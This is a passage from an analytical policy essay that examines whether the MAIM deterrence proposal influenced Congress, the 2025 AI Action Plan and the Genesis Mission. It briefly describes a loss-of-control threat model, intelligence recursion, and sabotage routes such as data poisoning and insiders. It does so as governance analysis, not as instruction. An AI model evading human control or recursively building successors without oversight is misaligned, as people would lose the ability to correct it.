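These citations measure MAIM's standing among researchers, most of whom already took superintelligence seriously, but not among governments. Government opinion matters more for MAIM than for most academic proposals because, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, MAIM can restrain a government only if that government believes in it.

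## The US Congress

Congress should be a good place to look for people who believe in MAIM, if MAIM can restrain only governments that believe in it. Congress would have to fund an AI Manhattan Project, and it holds much of its debate in public. It had also received a proposal for such a project less than four months before "Superintelligence Strategy" argued against one.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

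The proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report every year on what the economic relationship with China means for national security. The commission has twelve members and only gives advice. In November 2024 it made 32 recommendations, and according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the top one was an AGI programme. USCC's *Recommendations* says Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts.

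The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, which "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is closer to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call superintelligence than to most uses of "AGI". A supporter of the programme therefore couldn't easily reply to their paper that AGI is less powerful than superintelligence and that rivals would tolerate it.

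The commission was still promoting its proposal for an AGI programme in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed its vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another commissioner, Michael Kuiken. USCC's next annual report, the *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), which all twelve members approved, makes 28 recommendations and singles out ten as the most important. Nine of the ten are public, and none of those proposes an AGI programme. The other concerns "advanced technology competition" with China and is in a classified annex, so it could in principle be the same proposal. If the programme is instead among the other eighteen recommendations, it has fallen from first place to eleventh or lower.

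The paper came out between the two reports, but the commission gave no sign of having changed its mind about racing. In 2025 it asked Congress to adopt "Quantum First" by 2030 as a national goal, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with that proposal. The commission argued that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will gain an advantage in intelligence and targeting that will probably last, and that being first in quantum computing could have irreversible consequences. This is close to step 1 of the MAIM argument, applied mainly to a different technology. The commission concluded that America must be first, but didn't consider how China would respond to an American programme justified in these terms.

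The commission also presumes that China is racing towards code-breaking quantum computers and is probably concealing where its most advanced work takes place. Step 2 of the MAIM argument is that large AI projects are hard to hide. Both claims can be true, because quantum laboratories may be easier to hide than datacentres. But the commission expected China to hide its best work, so it was unlikely to put much faith in a scheme that depends on seeing that work.

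The recommendation may be missing because an annual report tends to follow the year's research, and in 2025 the commission was studying other subjects. It held six public hearings that year, on subjects such as Chinese manufacturing, space, energy and the Pacific, and none had AI in its title. Commissioners also travelled to southern California to visit quantum companies and universities. A change of leadership doesn't explain the omission, because the two men Axios interviewed about AGI were the commission's chair and vice chair in 2026.

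USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, again covers AI prominently, with a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), describes the main proposals. The commission wants independent safety evaluations and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary mentions neither an AGI programme nor MAIM, but it is a short news story about thirty recommendations, and the full report could mention either.

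The commission dropped the programme from its published priorities in 2025, and there is no sign yet that it restored the programme in 2026. No evidence links the change to the paper.

In its 2025 report, the USCC accuses China of sabotaging undersea cables. It also describes Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who have gained footholds in American power, water and communications systems that they could use in a crisis. The commission treats the hackers as a danger to the country in general, and makes an ordinary argument for stronger defences, recommending that utilities identify Chinese components and stop installing them or reduce the risk they pose. It does not connect the hacking to MAIM, although Hendrycks had named power plants as targets for stopping an AI project.

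### Five hearings

The table records whether MAIM and related ideas came up at five hearings, including the one at which two of the paper's authors testified.

| Hearing | Material examined | MAIM or the paper | Sabotage of AI projects | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce, 9 April 2025 (Schmidt and Wang) | Opening statements and Schmidt's written testimony | Not mentioned | Attacks on American systems, as something to defend against | Yes, from Schmidt |
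| House China committee, 25 June 2025 | Mark Beall's opening statement and two published accounts of the hearing | None found | None found | Yes, from Beall and at least two members |
| Senate Armed Services (cyber), 25 March 2025; House Oversight, 17 September 2025; House Science, 14 January 2026 | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is a large gap. The Senate hearing dealt with cyber matters and took place less than three weeks after the paper came out, so attacks on AI projects are more likely to have come up there than in most other places.

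The June hearing, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", is the most useful of the five because superintelligence was a main subject and no author of the paper was there to promote it. The AI blogger thezvi reviewed the video in *Congress Asks Better Questions* but did not produce a transcript, so he could have missed a passing mention of MAIM. But he quotes Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Wildeford listed three challenges it had revealed: commercial competition with China, the risk that any country loses control of superintelligence, and mass unemployment. As a co-author of one of the published critiques of MAIM, he would have been more likely than almost anyone to notice if a member had raised it.

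Several exchanges came near the subject. Representative Ritchie Torres said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He then asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, about "the Manhattan project framing". According to thezvi's summary, Clark answered that the framing was right about building the technology in America but wrong in that private companies were building it, and he agreed that the country needed more energy. The question gave Clark an opening to bring up the paper, but his answer was about who should run the project and did not address how China would react.

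Representative Neal Dunn asked Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, which big strategic mistakes Congress might make in a world with AGI. Mahnken named weak export controls and too much regulation. A believer in MAIM would have added a crash programme that frightens a nuclear power into attacking it.

Representative Dusty Johnson asked about the danger of putting datacentres abroad, and Beall said that the United States would then not ultimately own the chips or the AI. He wanted to build at home as much as possible but accepted some overseas sites because of the demand for energy. In this account of the exchange, nobody asked whether a foreign government might want to attack the datacentres, wherever they were.

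Representative Jill Tokuda stated half of step 1. In a passage that Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes, she asked whether a loss of control "by any nation-state, including our own" could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. The paper gives this risk as the reason that even a friendly country's superintelligence project endangers everybody. But warnings about loss of control are much older than the paper, and Tokuda said nothing about countries attacking one another's projects to prevent it.

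Hendrycks had hoped that officials who came to take superintelligence seriously would work out the strategic implications for themselves. Some members did take it seriously in June. Torres concluded that the winner of the race to build it would rule the century, and Representative Seth Moulton concluded that the world needed an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Neither publicly raised deterrence by sabotage.

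### Mark Beall's two races

The statements to Congress in this period that sound most like MAIM came from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He testified to the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". He said that if any nation, especially a hostile one, developed superintelligence under present conditions, the result could be an existential crisis.

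He recommended that America protect, promote and prepare. It should protect its technology from Chinese military researchers who buy, steal or download it. It should promote that technology and "dominate" by building and deploying AI faster, at home and abroad. On the need to prepare, he compared the present to the Cuban missile crisis, when the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war, and said that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived". He thought a treaty might be necessary to steer the competition away from "mutual destruction", and he was open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a deal, if the two sides could verify it.

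Beall's strategy resembles "Superintelligence Strategy." Both have three parts and borrow from the Cold War. Both call for America to compete hard but treat superintelligence as a special case, a race that no country can safely win. Beall's first two parts match the paper's nonproliferation and competitiveness fairly well, but his third is a negotiated agreement, while the paper's is the threat of sabotage. His statement doesn't go beyond step 1. It doesn't say that China would attack an American project or that America should be ready to attack a Chinese one, and it doesn't suggest that fear of attack might hold anyone back.

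Beall's use of the Cuban missile crisis does not make his testimony an echo of MAIM, because he used only the ending, in which two frightened governments both step back. In 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba before they were all ready, President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and prepared to bomb the sites, and the Soviet Union removed the missiles. The crisis is a better historical model for MAIM than mutual assured destruction is, because a state threatened to destroy a rival's dangerous project while it was still under construction, and the rival gave it up. If Beall had used the crisis this way, his testimony would count as an echo. The phrase "mutual destruction" is also weak evidence, since anyone who talks about nuclear weapons might use it.

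Beall therefore makes a separate Cold War analogy in his testimony. He may well have read the paper, since he works on the same subject in the same city, but he could have written his statement without having read it. Verification of an agreement is also a standard arms control proposal, so at most it parallels a measure in the paper.

Beall's calls for dominance and restraint are compatible as long as the two races can be kept apart. thezvi likes the distinction and thinks many people see only the first race, or pretend that only the first exists. But companies pursue both in the same buildings, with the same chips and often the same models. If America seeks dominance by building datacentres as fast as it can, Beijing has to guess which race they are for. A treaty would need the clear line that RAND's analysts found missing from MAIM.

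At the hearing, Moulton asked Beall what his Geneva-style agreement should cover. Beall first discussed systems connected to strategic missiles, then a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. He had just brought up superintelligence when Moulton's time ran out.

### Bills

None of the bills described here contains a provision that would clearly adopt MAIM. Such a provision might fund cyberweapons against foreign AI training and publicly declare them a deterrent, require companies to leave large AI projects open to a rival state's spies, or direct the president to agree with China on which projects are unacceptable.

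Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the China committee's senior Democrat, used the June hearing to announce an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. He wanted the rule to cover Chinese as well as American AI, but he did not explain how an American statute would bind a laboratory in Beijing. MAIM is one answer to that difficulty, because a state can threaten AI projects outside its legal jurisdiction, but Krishnamoorthi did not make the connection. In the same week, he and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a data security bill to stop the US government from using Chinese AI models.

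Much of the other legislation is about chips. In its 2025 report, the USCC asked Congress to have the Commerce Department require tracking technology on export-controlled chips. It also proposed moving from a "sell" to a "rent" model, in which customers in countries like China could use the most powerful chips only through the cloud. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report anything suspicious. Tracking, like the location checks in the Chip Security Act, is a parallel measure.

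By late 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach chip controls to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft language borrowed from four bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The updated OVERWATCH text would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, which would rule out the commission's rental scheme. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding some chip restrictions. A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia had prompted the push by reviving suspicions about how restricted chips were reaching China. To calm Congress, Nvidia promised to make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips were. The paper recommends this kind of verification, but the reason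 for it here was still smuggling.

Members of Congress can vote for these controls without having any view on whether China might sabotage American AI. Members who did accept MAIM might hesitate to support a permanent ban because of Robert Wright's worry about the chip factories in Taiwan. But *Superintelligence Strategy* supports export restrictions, so a vote for the ban isn't evidence for or against MAIM's influence.

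The FRONTIER Act deals with AI development itself. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors would want rivals to know about this kind of work, since it could turn an ordinary commercial project into a bid for superintelligence. But the bill, as described, sets domestic rules for AI companies. To serve MAIM, the disclosures would have to reach Beijing in a form it trusted, and Chinese laboratories would have to disclose something in return.

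A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus formed in the House the same month, with more than two dozen members from both parties. One of its chairs is Nathaniel Moran, who had asked at the June hearing about AI systems doing their own research. The caucus plans to respond rapidly when AI systems "malfunction or are compromised", with members drawing on contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes. The word "malfunction" here does not refer to mutual assured AI malfunction.

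This comparison leaves out the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which is an important gap because Congress often uses the defence bill to instruct the Pentagon on new technology. The next Congress will have different priorities. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and according to Lau and colleagues the incoming chairs have promised inquiries into AI companies, chip sales, datacentres and surveillance, among other things. Deterrence between AI powers is not among the topics they list.

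### How far a transcript reaches

A full transcript shows whether anyone cited MAIM at a hearing. It is a less reliable guide to what members think, partly because each member usually gets only about five minutes, including the answers. Moulton's time ran out before Beall finished replying, and Tokuda asked about superintelligence last, leaving too little time for an answer. Witnesses can also send written answers afterwards, and committees may publish them months later in a separate document, which a search of the transcript would miss.

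Committees also choose their witnesses. If a think-tank analyst had explained MAIM in June, the record would show that the analyst knew about it and that members had heard it, but not that the members agreed. A witness who doesn't mention MAIM may still know about it. Schmidt and Wang did not mention it in their opening remarks, although they co-wrote the paper that proposed it.

Members also hear much in private that is never transcribed. But a legislator who took the idea seriously would probably ask about it in public eventually. The obvious questions for a general or an intelligence chief are whether China could stop an American training run and whether the answer should change what America builds. Torres came closest when he asked about the Manhattan Project, but he was asking a company that was building the technology, and he did not ask what China would do.

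## The July 2025 AI Action Plan compared with the proposal

Congress made only scattered remarks about superintelligence, but the executive branch set out its AI policy in a single 28-page document, which is much easier to compare with "Superintelligence Strategy". On 23 July 2025, three of President Trump's senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, published the White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its three pillars are innovation (mostly less regulation and wider use of AI), infrastructure (datacentres, chip factories and electricity), and international diplomacy and security (selling American AI to allies while keeping advanced chips from adversaries). The law firm Katten, in *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, counts more than 90 federal policy actions in the plan.

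On the plan's opening page, Trump writes that national security demands "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Taken at face value, this is an ambition that rivals would answer with sabotage if MAIM is right.

However, the plan's goal of dominance is older than the paper. Trump signed the executive order behind the plan on 23 January 2025, six weeks before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published. According to *The AI Action Plan*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the order required the three officials to submit a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Replacing dominance with deterrence would have meant ignoring their instructions, so the stated goal isn't evidence that they considered and rejected MAIM.

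### What a word search finds

The plan does not contain the words "superintelligence", "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "deterrence", "sabotage", "malfunction" or "MAIM", so it does not cite the paper. It contains "dominance" eight times, including twice in the name of an energy council.

The lack of a citation to Hendrycks's paper is weak evidence about what the plan's drafters had read, because all thirty of the plan's footnotes refer to laws, executive orders and other government material, including a speech by Vice President Vance. The plan also does not credit IAPS for location checks on chips, although IAPS had published a full report on the idea the year before.

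The absence of the term "AGI" from the plan is also less significant than it may seem, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not find the term very useful. AI can be very good at one task and very poor at another, so there is no clear moment when AGI arrives. They advise governments to watch for three abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. The White House wants officials to test the most powerful models for dangers in cyberattack and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. These tests cover the first two abilities, but the plan does not address AI that conducts AI research on its own.

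That ability matters most for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superintelligence, if it emerges, will come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A recursion could lead to either danger in step 1 of the MAIM argument, a monopoly or a loss of control. A supporter of the paper therefore has good reason to complain that the plan omits this ability, but little reason to complain that the White House avoided the word AGI.

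The Action Plan does not use the word "sabotage", but it covers some forms of it. The White House warns about disloyal insiders, foreign equipment in datacentres and in the power and telecommunications systems that serve them, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material that an AI system learns from. Hendrycks and colleagues list poisoned data and insiders among the ways to disable a rival's project. The White House treats these as ordinary security problems and proposes ordinary defences. It does not suggest that American projects might provoke such attacks, or that the United States should be able to carry them out.

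### The two documents element by element

The table uses the grades set out at the start of this reference. Security has two rows because the White House treats private laboratories differently from its own datacentres.

| Element | Hendrycks and colleagues | White House | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | No state gains a strategic monopoly; the West stays at the forefront | "Unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance | Departure, at least in wording |
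| Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Spy on rival projects and identify the destabilising ones | Collect and share intelligence on projects that may affect national security | Parallel measure |
| Export controls and chip location checks | Licences, more inspectors, chips that stop working in unauthorised places | Stronger enforcement; "explore" location checks | Parallel measure |
| Security of AI laboratories | Keep out terrorists and disloyal insiders | Help companies guard against hackers and insiders | Parallel measure |
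| Security of datacentres | No fortification against rival powers | Military and intelligence datacentres that can resist the most capable states | Departure, limited in scope |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Mandatory government testing | Government testing in partnership with developers | Parallel measure |
| Open-weight models | No release of models that could help make weapons of mass destruction | Encourage open models; the developer decides | Departure |
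| Domestic chip manufacturing | Subsidise factories at home | Bring manufacturing back to the United States | Parallel measure |
| Transparency or inspection between rivals | Mutual observation, inspection, perhaps AI inspectors | Nothing | Absent |
| Escalation thresholds | A ladder of responses that each side understands | Nothing | Absent |

No row is graded as an echo. Five are graded as parallel measures, and in several of these the two documents propose similar steps for different reasons.

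The plan's passage on chip manufacturing shows no sign of coming from the paper. Congress had already subsidised chip factories through the CHIPS Act of 2022, and the plan keeps the office that runs the programme. Hendrycks and colleagues want domestic factories mainly because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the West's supply of advanced chips. The White House cites jobs, technological leadership and disruption "by foreign rivals", but never mentions Taiwan, possibly because diplomats preferred to leave it out.

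The two documents also differ on whom chip controls should target. "Superintelligence Strategy" compares advanced chips to uranium, which the United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to keep from terrorists. It expresses hope that China will start guarding its own chips if the United States does. The Action Plan seeks to deny the chips to "foreign adversaries" and mentions no shared interest with China.

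The plan makes testing voluntary, whereas the paper would make it compulsory. They also differ on liability. Hendrycks and colleagues would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its AI to cause significant harm, such as by building a weapon of mass destruction. The White House asks for a review of Federal Trade Commission cases to remove theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". Those cases are very different from bioterrorism, but the White House is generally moving towards less liability.

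The White House would also open federal land to datacentre builders. The paper wants large datacentres far from cities to spare civilians from a strike, and much federal land is remote. But this measure is in a section on faster permits, and protecting civilians is not one of its aims.

The plan and the proposal disagree about open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues call it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and they want an international ban on releasing models with an expert virologist's skills. They think such limits are needed alongside MAIM because deterrence works only on rational actors. The White House says open models have "geostrategic value" and makes no exception for dangerous ones.

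In practice the disagreement may be smaller. The Center for AI Safety points out that the plan's specific measures mostly give computing resources to academics, who are unlikely to build the most powerful models. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the plan, Caleb Withers argues that Chinese open models were then ahead of American ones in capability and use, and that closing the gap was the right priority. He says the plan arguably leaves room for restrictions later.

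Hendrycks and colleagues also sort policies into low, medium and high control, and recommend the medium option every time. Under their scheme, the White House chose close to low control for open weights, between low and medium for regulating domestic companies, and high control for the security of its own most sensitive datacentres. A plan modelled on the paper would probably have included more medium-control policies.

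### Intelligence on foreign AI projects

The White House wants the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, the National Security Council and others to prioritize gathering and sharing intelligence on advanced AI projects abroad that could affect American security. Of the plan's measures, MAIM would need this one first, because a state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. Espionage is also the lowest rung of the paper's escalation ladder.

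The instruction is a single sentence and gives no purpose for the intelligence. It appears in the section "Enable AI Adoption", directly after a proposal to compare how widely American and foreign security agencies use AI. That placement suggests the government wants to know how it compares with its rivals. An official preparing to threaten sabotage would also need to know where a rival trains its models, what supplies the power, and which staff might cooperate.

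Two analysts welcomed the measure without mentioning deterrence. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw in it the beginnings of a "net assessment", a continuing comparison of a country's strengths with its rivals'. He had written about the need for one in 2024, before the paper was published. Oliver Guest, a researcher at IAPS, pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose progress had surprised many policymakers a few months earlier. He wrote that more warning would help American leaders plan "any responses that are needed". Such responses could include sabotage, but also export controls, more research funding or a phone call to Beijing.

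The rest of the plan suggests that this measure only parallels MAIM. Under MAIM, both sides benefit from seeing each other's projects, because each is then less likely to attack by mistake. The White House wants to see Chinese projects while keeping Chinese spies out of American ones, which is what governments have long wanted from their intelligence services. The measure could still be MAIM under another name, since a government that planned to threaten Chinese AI projects would be unlikely to announce it in a public document.

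### Datacentres that could keep out a superpower

The White House wants AI datacentres for military and intelligence use to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Hendrycks and colleagues reject that standard for AI developers, partly because they think it would make escalation under MAIM more likely.

The two positions may still be compatible, because they concern different facilities. The White House is referring to facilities where agencies will run models on some of the government's most sensitive data. Spies who got in could read American intelligence reports, and deterrence doesn't require the United States to allow that. MAIM concerns projects that develop dangerous new AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to leave ordinary uses of AI alone, and using a finished model to sort satellite photographs doesn't look much like a bid for superintelligence.

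The White House asks for much less at private laboratories, where companies train frontier models. Agencies would work with the leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The plan also proposes a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, although the centre would mainly serve critical infrastructure. The paper recommends similar help for AI companies, modelled on an existing programme for sharing cyber intelligence.

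The division between running models and training them may not last. Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS urged the administration to make its contractors train and fine-tune military and intelligence models in the secure datacentres too, since a foreign state could also attack at those stages. This is sensible for anyone worried about a corrupted military model, but it would put AI development inside a facility that China could neither inspect nor penetrate. Chinese officials would have to guess what was happening there, which the paper's advice against hardening is meant to prevent.

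The White House also asks agencies to write new technical standards for these datacentres with industry. A company could later adopt the standards for its commercial facilities without anyone in government deciding that it should. Even then, much of the protection would be against hackers and spies. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no datacentre above ground can withstand hypersonic missiles, and an attacker could also attack a datacentre's power supply. The United States would have made milder sabotage harder but left violent sabotage possible, which is the outcome that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear most.

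The plan therefore departs from MAIM here, but only slightly. If the standard remains limited to intelligence data, it hardly affects the balance that Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve. Shaun Ee of IAPS praised the plan's attention to security, saying it would be a shame to invest heavily in AI and see the investment stolen "or worse, sabotaged". Most people who think about sabotage want to prevent it, and only someone already persuaded by MAIM would see a drawback in doing so.

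### A lead or a monopoly

Roughly, the plan matches the paper on nonproliferation and competitiveness and differs from it on deterrence, but each part of this comparison needs qualification.

The Action Plan and the proposal agree strongly on competitiveness. Both call for chip factories, a domestic drone industry, and wide use of AI in the armed forces. The main gap in this area is immigration. Hendrycks and colleagues want easier visas for foreign AI scientists, while the White House plan does not mention the subject.

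The plan and the proposal only partly agree on nonproliferation. The Center for AI Safety writes that the plan "forgoes AI nonproliferation", objecting to the plan's offer to export America's whole range of AI technology, from chips to finished models, to every country willing to join an American alliance. Unless those countries have strong security, malicious actors could obtain dangerous capabilities through them. The White House tightened export rules for adversaries while loosening them for many other countries. Janet Egan of CNAS describes the same change more favourably, as a move from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it.

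Whether the plan contradicts deterrence depends on what "dominance" means. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many situations, but they would keep a working nuclear deterrent. With a strategic monopoly, it could overturn the nuclear balance and decide its rivals' fate. On a narrow reading of the paper, only a bid for a strategic monopoly would necessarily provoke sabotage.

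The AI Action Plan can be read as compatible with MAIM. It says that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and that America should win this race as it won the space race. The Soviet Union lost the race to the moon but still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The plan also contains no AI Manhattan Project. Private companies are to lead, while the government speeds up permits, strengthens the power grid, trains electricians and helps exporters. Beijing could dislike all of these measures without fearing for its survival. On this reading, the plan belongs under the MAIM paper's heading of competitiveness.

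This is a fair description of most of the ninety-odd actions, but it has two weaknesses. First, the paper doesn't consistently draw the line at strategic monopoly. Its abstract says that rivals will sabotage an aggressive bid for "unilateral AI dominance", and its chapter on MAIM says that superpowers will not accept "a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Either phrase could describe what the White House says it wants.

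The other weakness is that the White House's private intentions don't settle the matter. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state should expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project is too dangerous. A Chinese analyst would read that America means to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and that nobody is to challenge its position. The analyst would find no stated limit to American ambition in the plan. The White House names no kind of AI research that American companies should avoid or carry out only under observation. A government that wanted a lead but not a monopoly could say so and offer some way to check. The plan's diplomatic pillar is about winning over allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

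The word "dominance" may alarm even friendly governments. Chilukuri warned that it fits poorly with asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. China is unlikely to interpret the word more generously than allies would.

The plan contains little about deterrence. It contradicts MAIM in the wording of its goal, in its standard for one class of datacentre and, less directly, in its support for open models. It omits the measures that would keep mutual deterrence stable, such as inspections and agreed thresholds. The closest it comes is a section on incident response, in which agencies prepare for the failure of AI systems. A government worried about MAIM would also want to know whether a foreign state had caused the failure, and how to respond.

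### Who noticed the gap

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, compared the plan with "Superintelligence Strategy" on the day the plan came out. In *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (2025), he supports most of the plan, including its rejection of comprehensive regulation, but calls it "conspicuously silent" on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. As an example of what a fuller policy might involve, he points to the paper's warnings of arms races and strategic sabotage and its call for "novel deterrence doctrines". He then asks what the Trump version would be.

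This citation is useful because Pethokoukis is outside the small circle of people who write about superintelligence for a living. But MAIM is not his main concern, and he doesn't use the name. He worries about machines that could outthink their creators and act against their wishes, which is only the loss-of-control half of step 1. He doesn't say that an American race for dominance might lead China to attack. He lists deterrence alongside tighter control of computing power, oversight of datacentres and better testing.

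The Center for AI Safety had the strongest reason to compare the plan with the paper, but its newsletter stops short of doing so. The Center lists eight safety measures in the plan, including chip location checks and biosecurity, and calls the focus on safety surprisingly strong. It criticises the "zero-sum race narrative", arguing that a country can benefit from AI without dominating it, as general-purpose technologies such as electricity have benefited people far beyond the countries that led their development. It adds that racing for dominance creates its own risks, and that the United States will have to manage its competition with China as well as speed it up. The newsletter doesn't discuss sabotage, and it mentions the paper only in a list of links at the end.

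The Center, Hendrycks's organisation, did not use MAIM to criticise the Action Plan. It may have judged that a general audience would find the argument strange, or that praising location checks was a better use of its influence.

The reaction from IAPS was similar. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who had both written about MAIM, commented on the plan without mentioning deterrence. Wildeford praised its ambition and called for urgent action on chip smuggling. Delaney wanted more transparency from American AI developers, partly because their unreleased models may be ahead of anything an adversary has. Guest and his colleague Joe O'Brien said that the focus on winning plays down the danger of AI that no human controls. They called such AI a possible "shared competitor" of America and China, and suggested that the two countries negotiate an agreement, without threats, to keep AI systems reasoning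 in human language so that people can follow what the systems are doing.

Other commentators described the plan in its own terms. Ford (2025) wrote in the Lawfare article *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that it aimed at American "supremacy" in the race with China. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2025) was especially pleased with the section on testing frontier models for national security risks.

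The next day the White House published dozens of compliments from companies and lobby groups in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, Anthropic says that many of the recommendations reflect its response to the government's request for ideas, and the wholesalers' association makes a similar claim. CNAS and IAPS had also responded. Some of these responses were submitted in March, the month the paper came out. Because so many contributors asked for overlapping things, a measure's appearance in both documents doesn't show that it came from the paper.

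The White House left superintelligence out of the plan, possibly because it seemed too far away. The plan's stated purpose is to set policy goals for "near-term execution" by federal agencies. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the main staff drafter was Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office.

Another possible reason is political. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* credited the administration with producing a plan acceptable to both AI safety groups and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Hendrycks and colleagues quote, as a warning, Andreessen's description of AI as "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable." Andreessen and the safety groups could agree on testing and power lines, but a chapter on superintelligence would probably have divided them. A third possibility is that officials discussed deterrence but kept the discussion classified.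 Ball, or one of the three officials who signed the plan, could say which explanation is right and whether the paper ever came up.

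## Other US executive policy and other governments

The AI Action Plan promised dominance but did not include an AI Manhattan Project. Four months later, the Trump administration began a programme that it compared to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs the programme. Its secretary, Chris Wright, had talked of a new Manhattan Project in March 2025, when Hendrycks and his co-authors were warning against the idea.

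### The Genesis Mission

Trump signed the executive order on 24 November 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In it, he writes that America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and needs a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared the mission's scale to the Apollo programme.

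The order's instructions are about science. The Energy Department must combine its laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing and the government's scientific data into one platform. Researchers will use it to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to test hypotheses and automate parts of research. Trump gave Wright 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and until 21 August 2026 to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The order does not contain the words "superintelligence", "AGI", "deterrence" or "sabotage".

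Hendrycks and colleagues fear a project in which the US government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry, to channel AI chips into a compound in the American desert. Leading researchers would work there with the stated goal of building superintelligence and gaining a strategic monopoly. The Genesis Mission has a different goal and spreads its work across existing laboratories, universities and companies. Trump's order does not requisition chips, and much of the work depends on available funding, whereas the original Manhattan Project, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, took 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The order also asks officials to look for opportunities to collaborate with foreign scientists, which would be unusual in a project meant to overpower the rest of the world.

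The Genesis Mission is therefore not the kind of project that the paper warned against. Private companies' projects are closer to it. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some of the most powerful corporations were already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence.

A Chinese analyst could still find reasons to worry. The order promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development" and lists semiconductors among its priority fields, and nothing in it stops the department from using its research agents to improve AI. That would be a step towards the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. Some of the work will take place at national security sites, under classification rules and strict vetting of users. From outside, a large training run for fusion research might look much like one for a more alarming purpose. The order does not provide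 for the inspections that the paper recommends in such cases.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests that the order's drafters were not worried about the paper's warning. If they had accepted it, they would probably have compared the programme only to Apollo, which would have sounded just as ambitious and much less like a weapon. The order's wording departs from MAIM, but its substance is consistent with the paper's advice on competitiveness.

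The administration's later strategies for national security, defence and military AI would be a better test, because writing them requires thinking about attacks. This comparison does not cover those strategies, the voluntary reviews of AI models before release, or the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, so it cannot show whether any of them cites or echoes MAIM.

### The alarm over Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Hendrycks had thought this kind of advance would make MAIM urgent. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that both the US and Chinese governments were alarmed (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Before Trump's visit to China that May, the two governments quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI.

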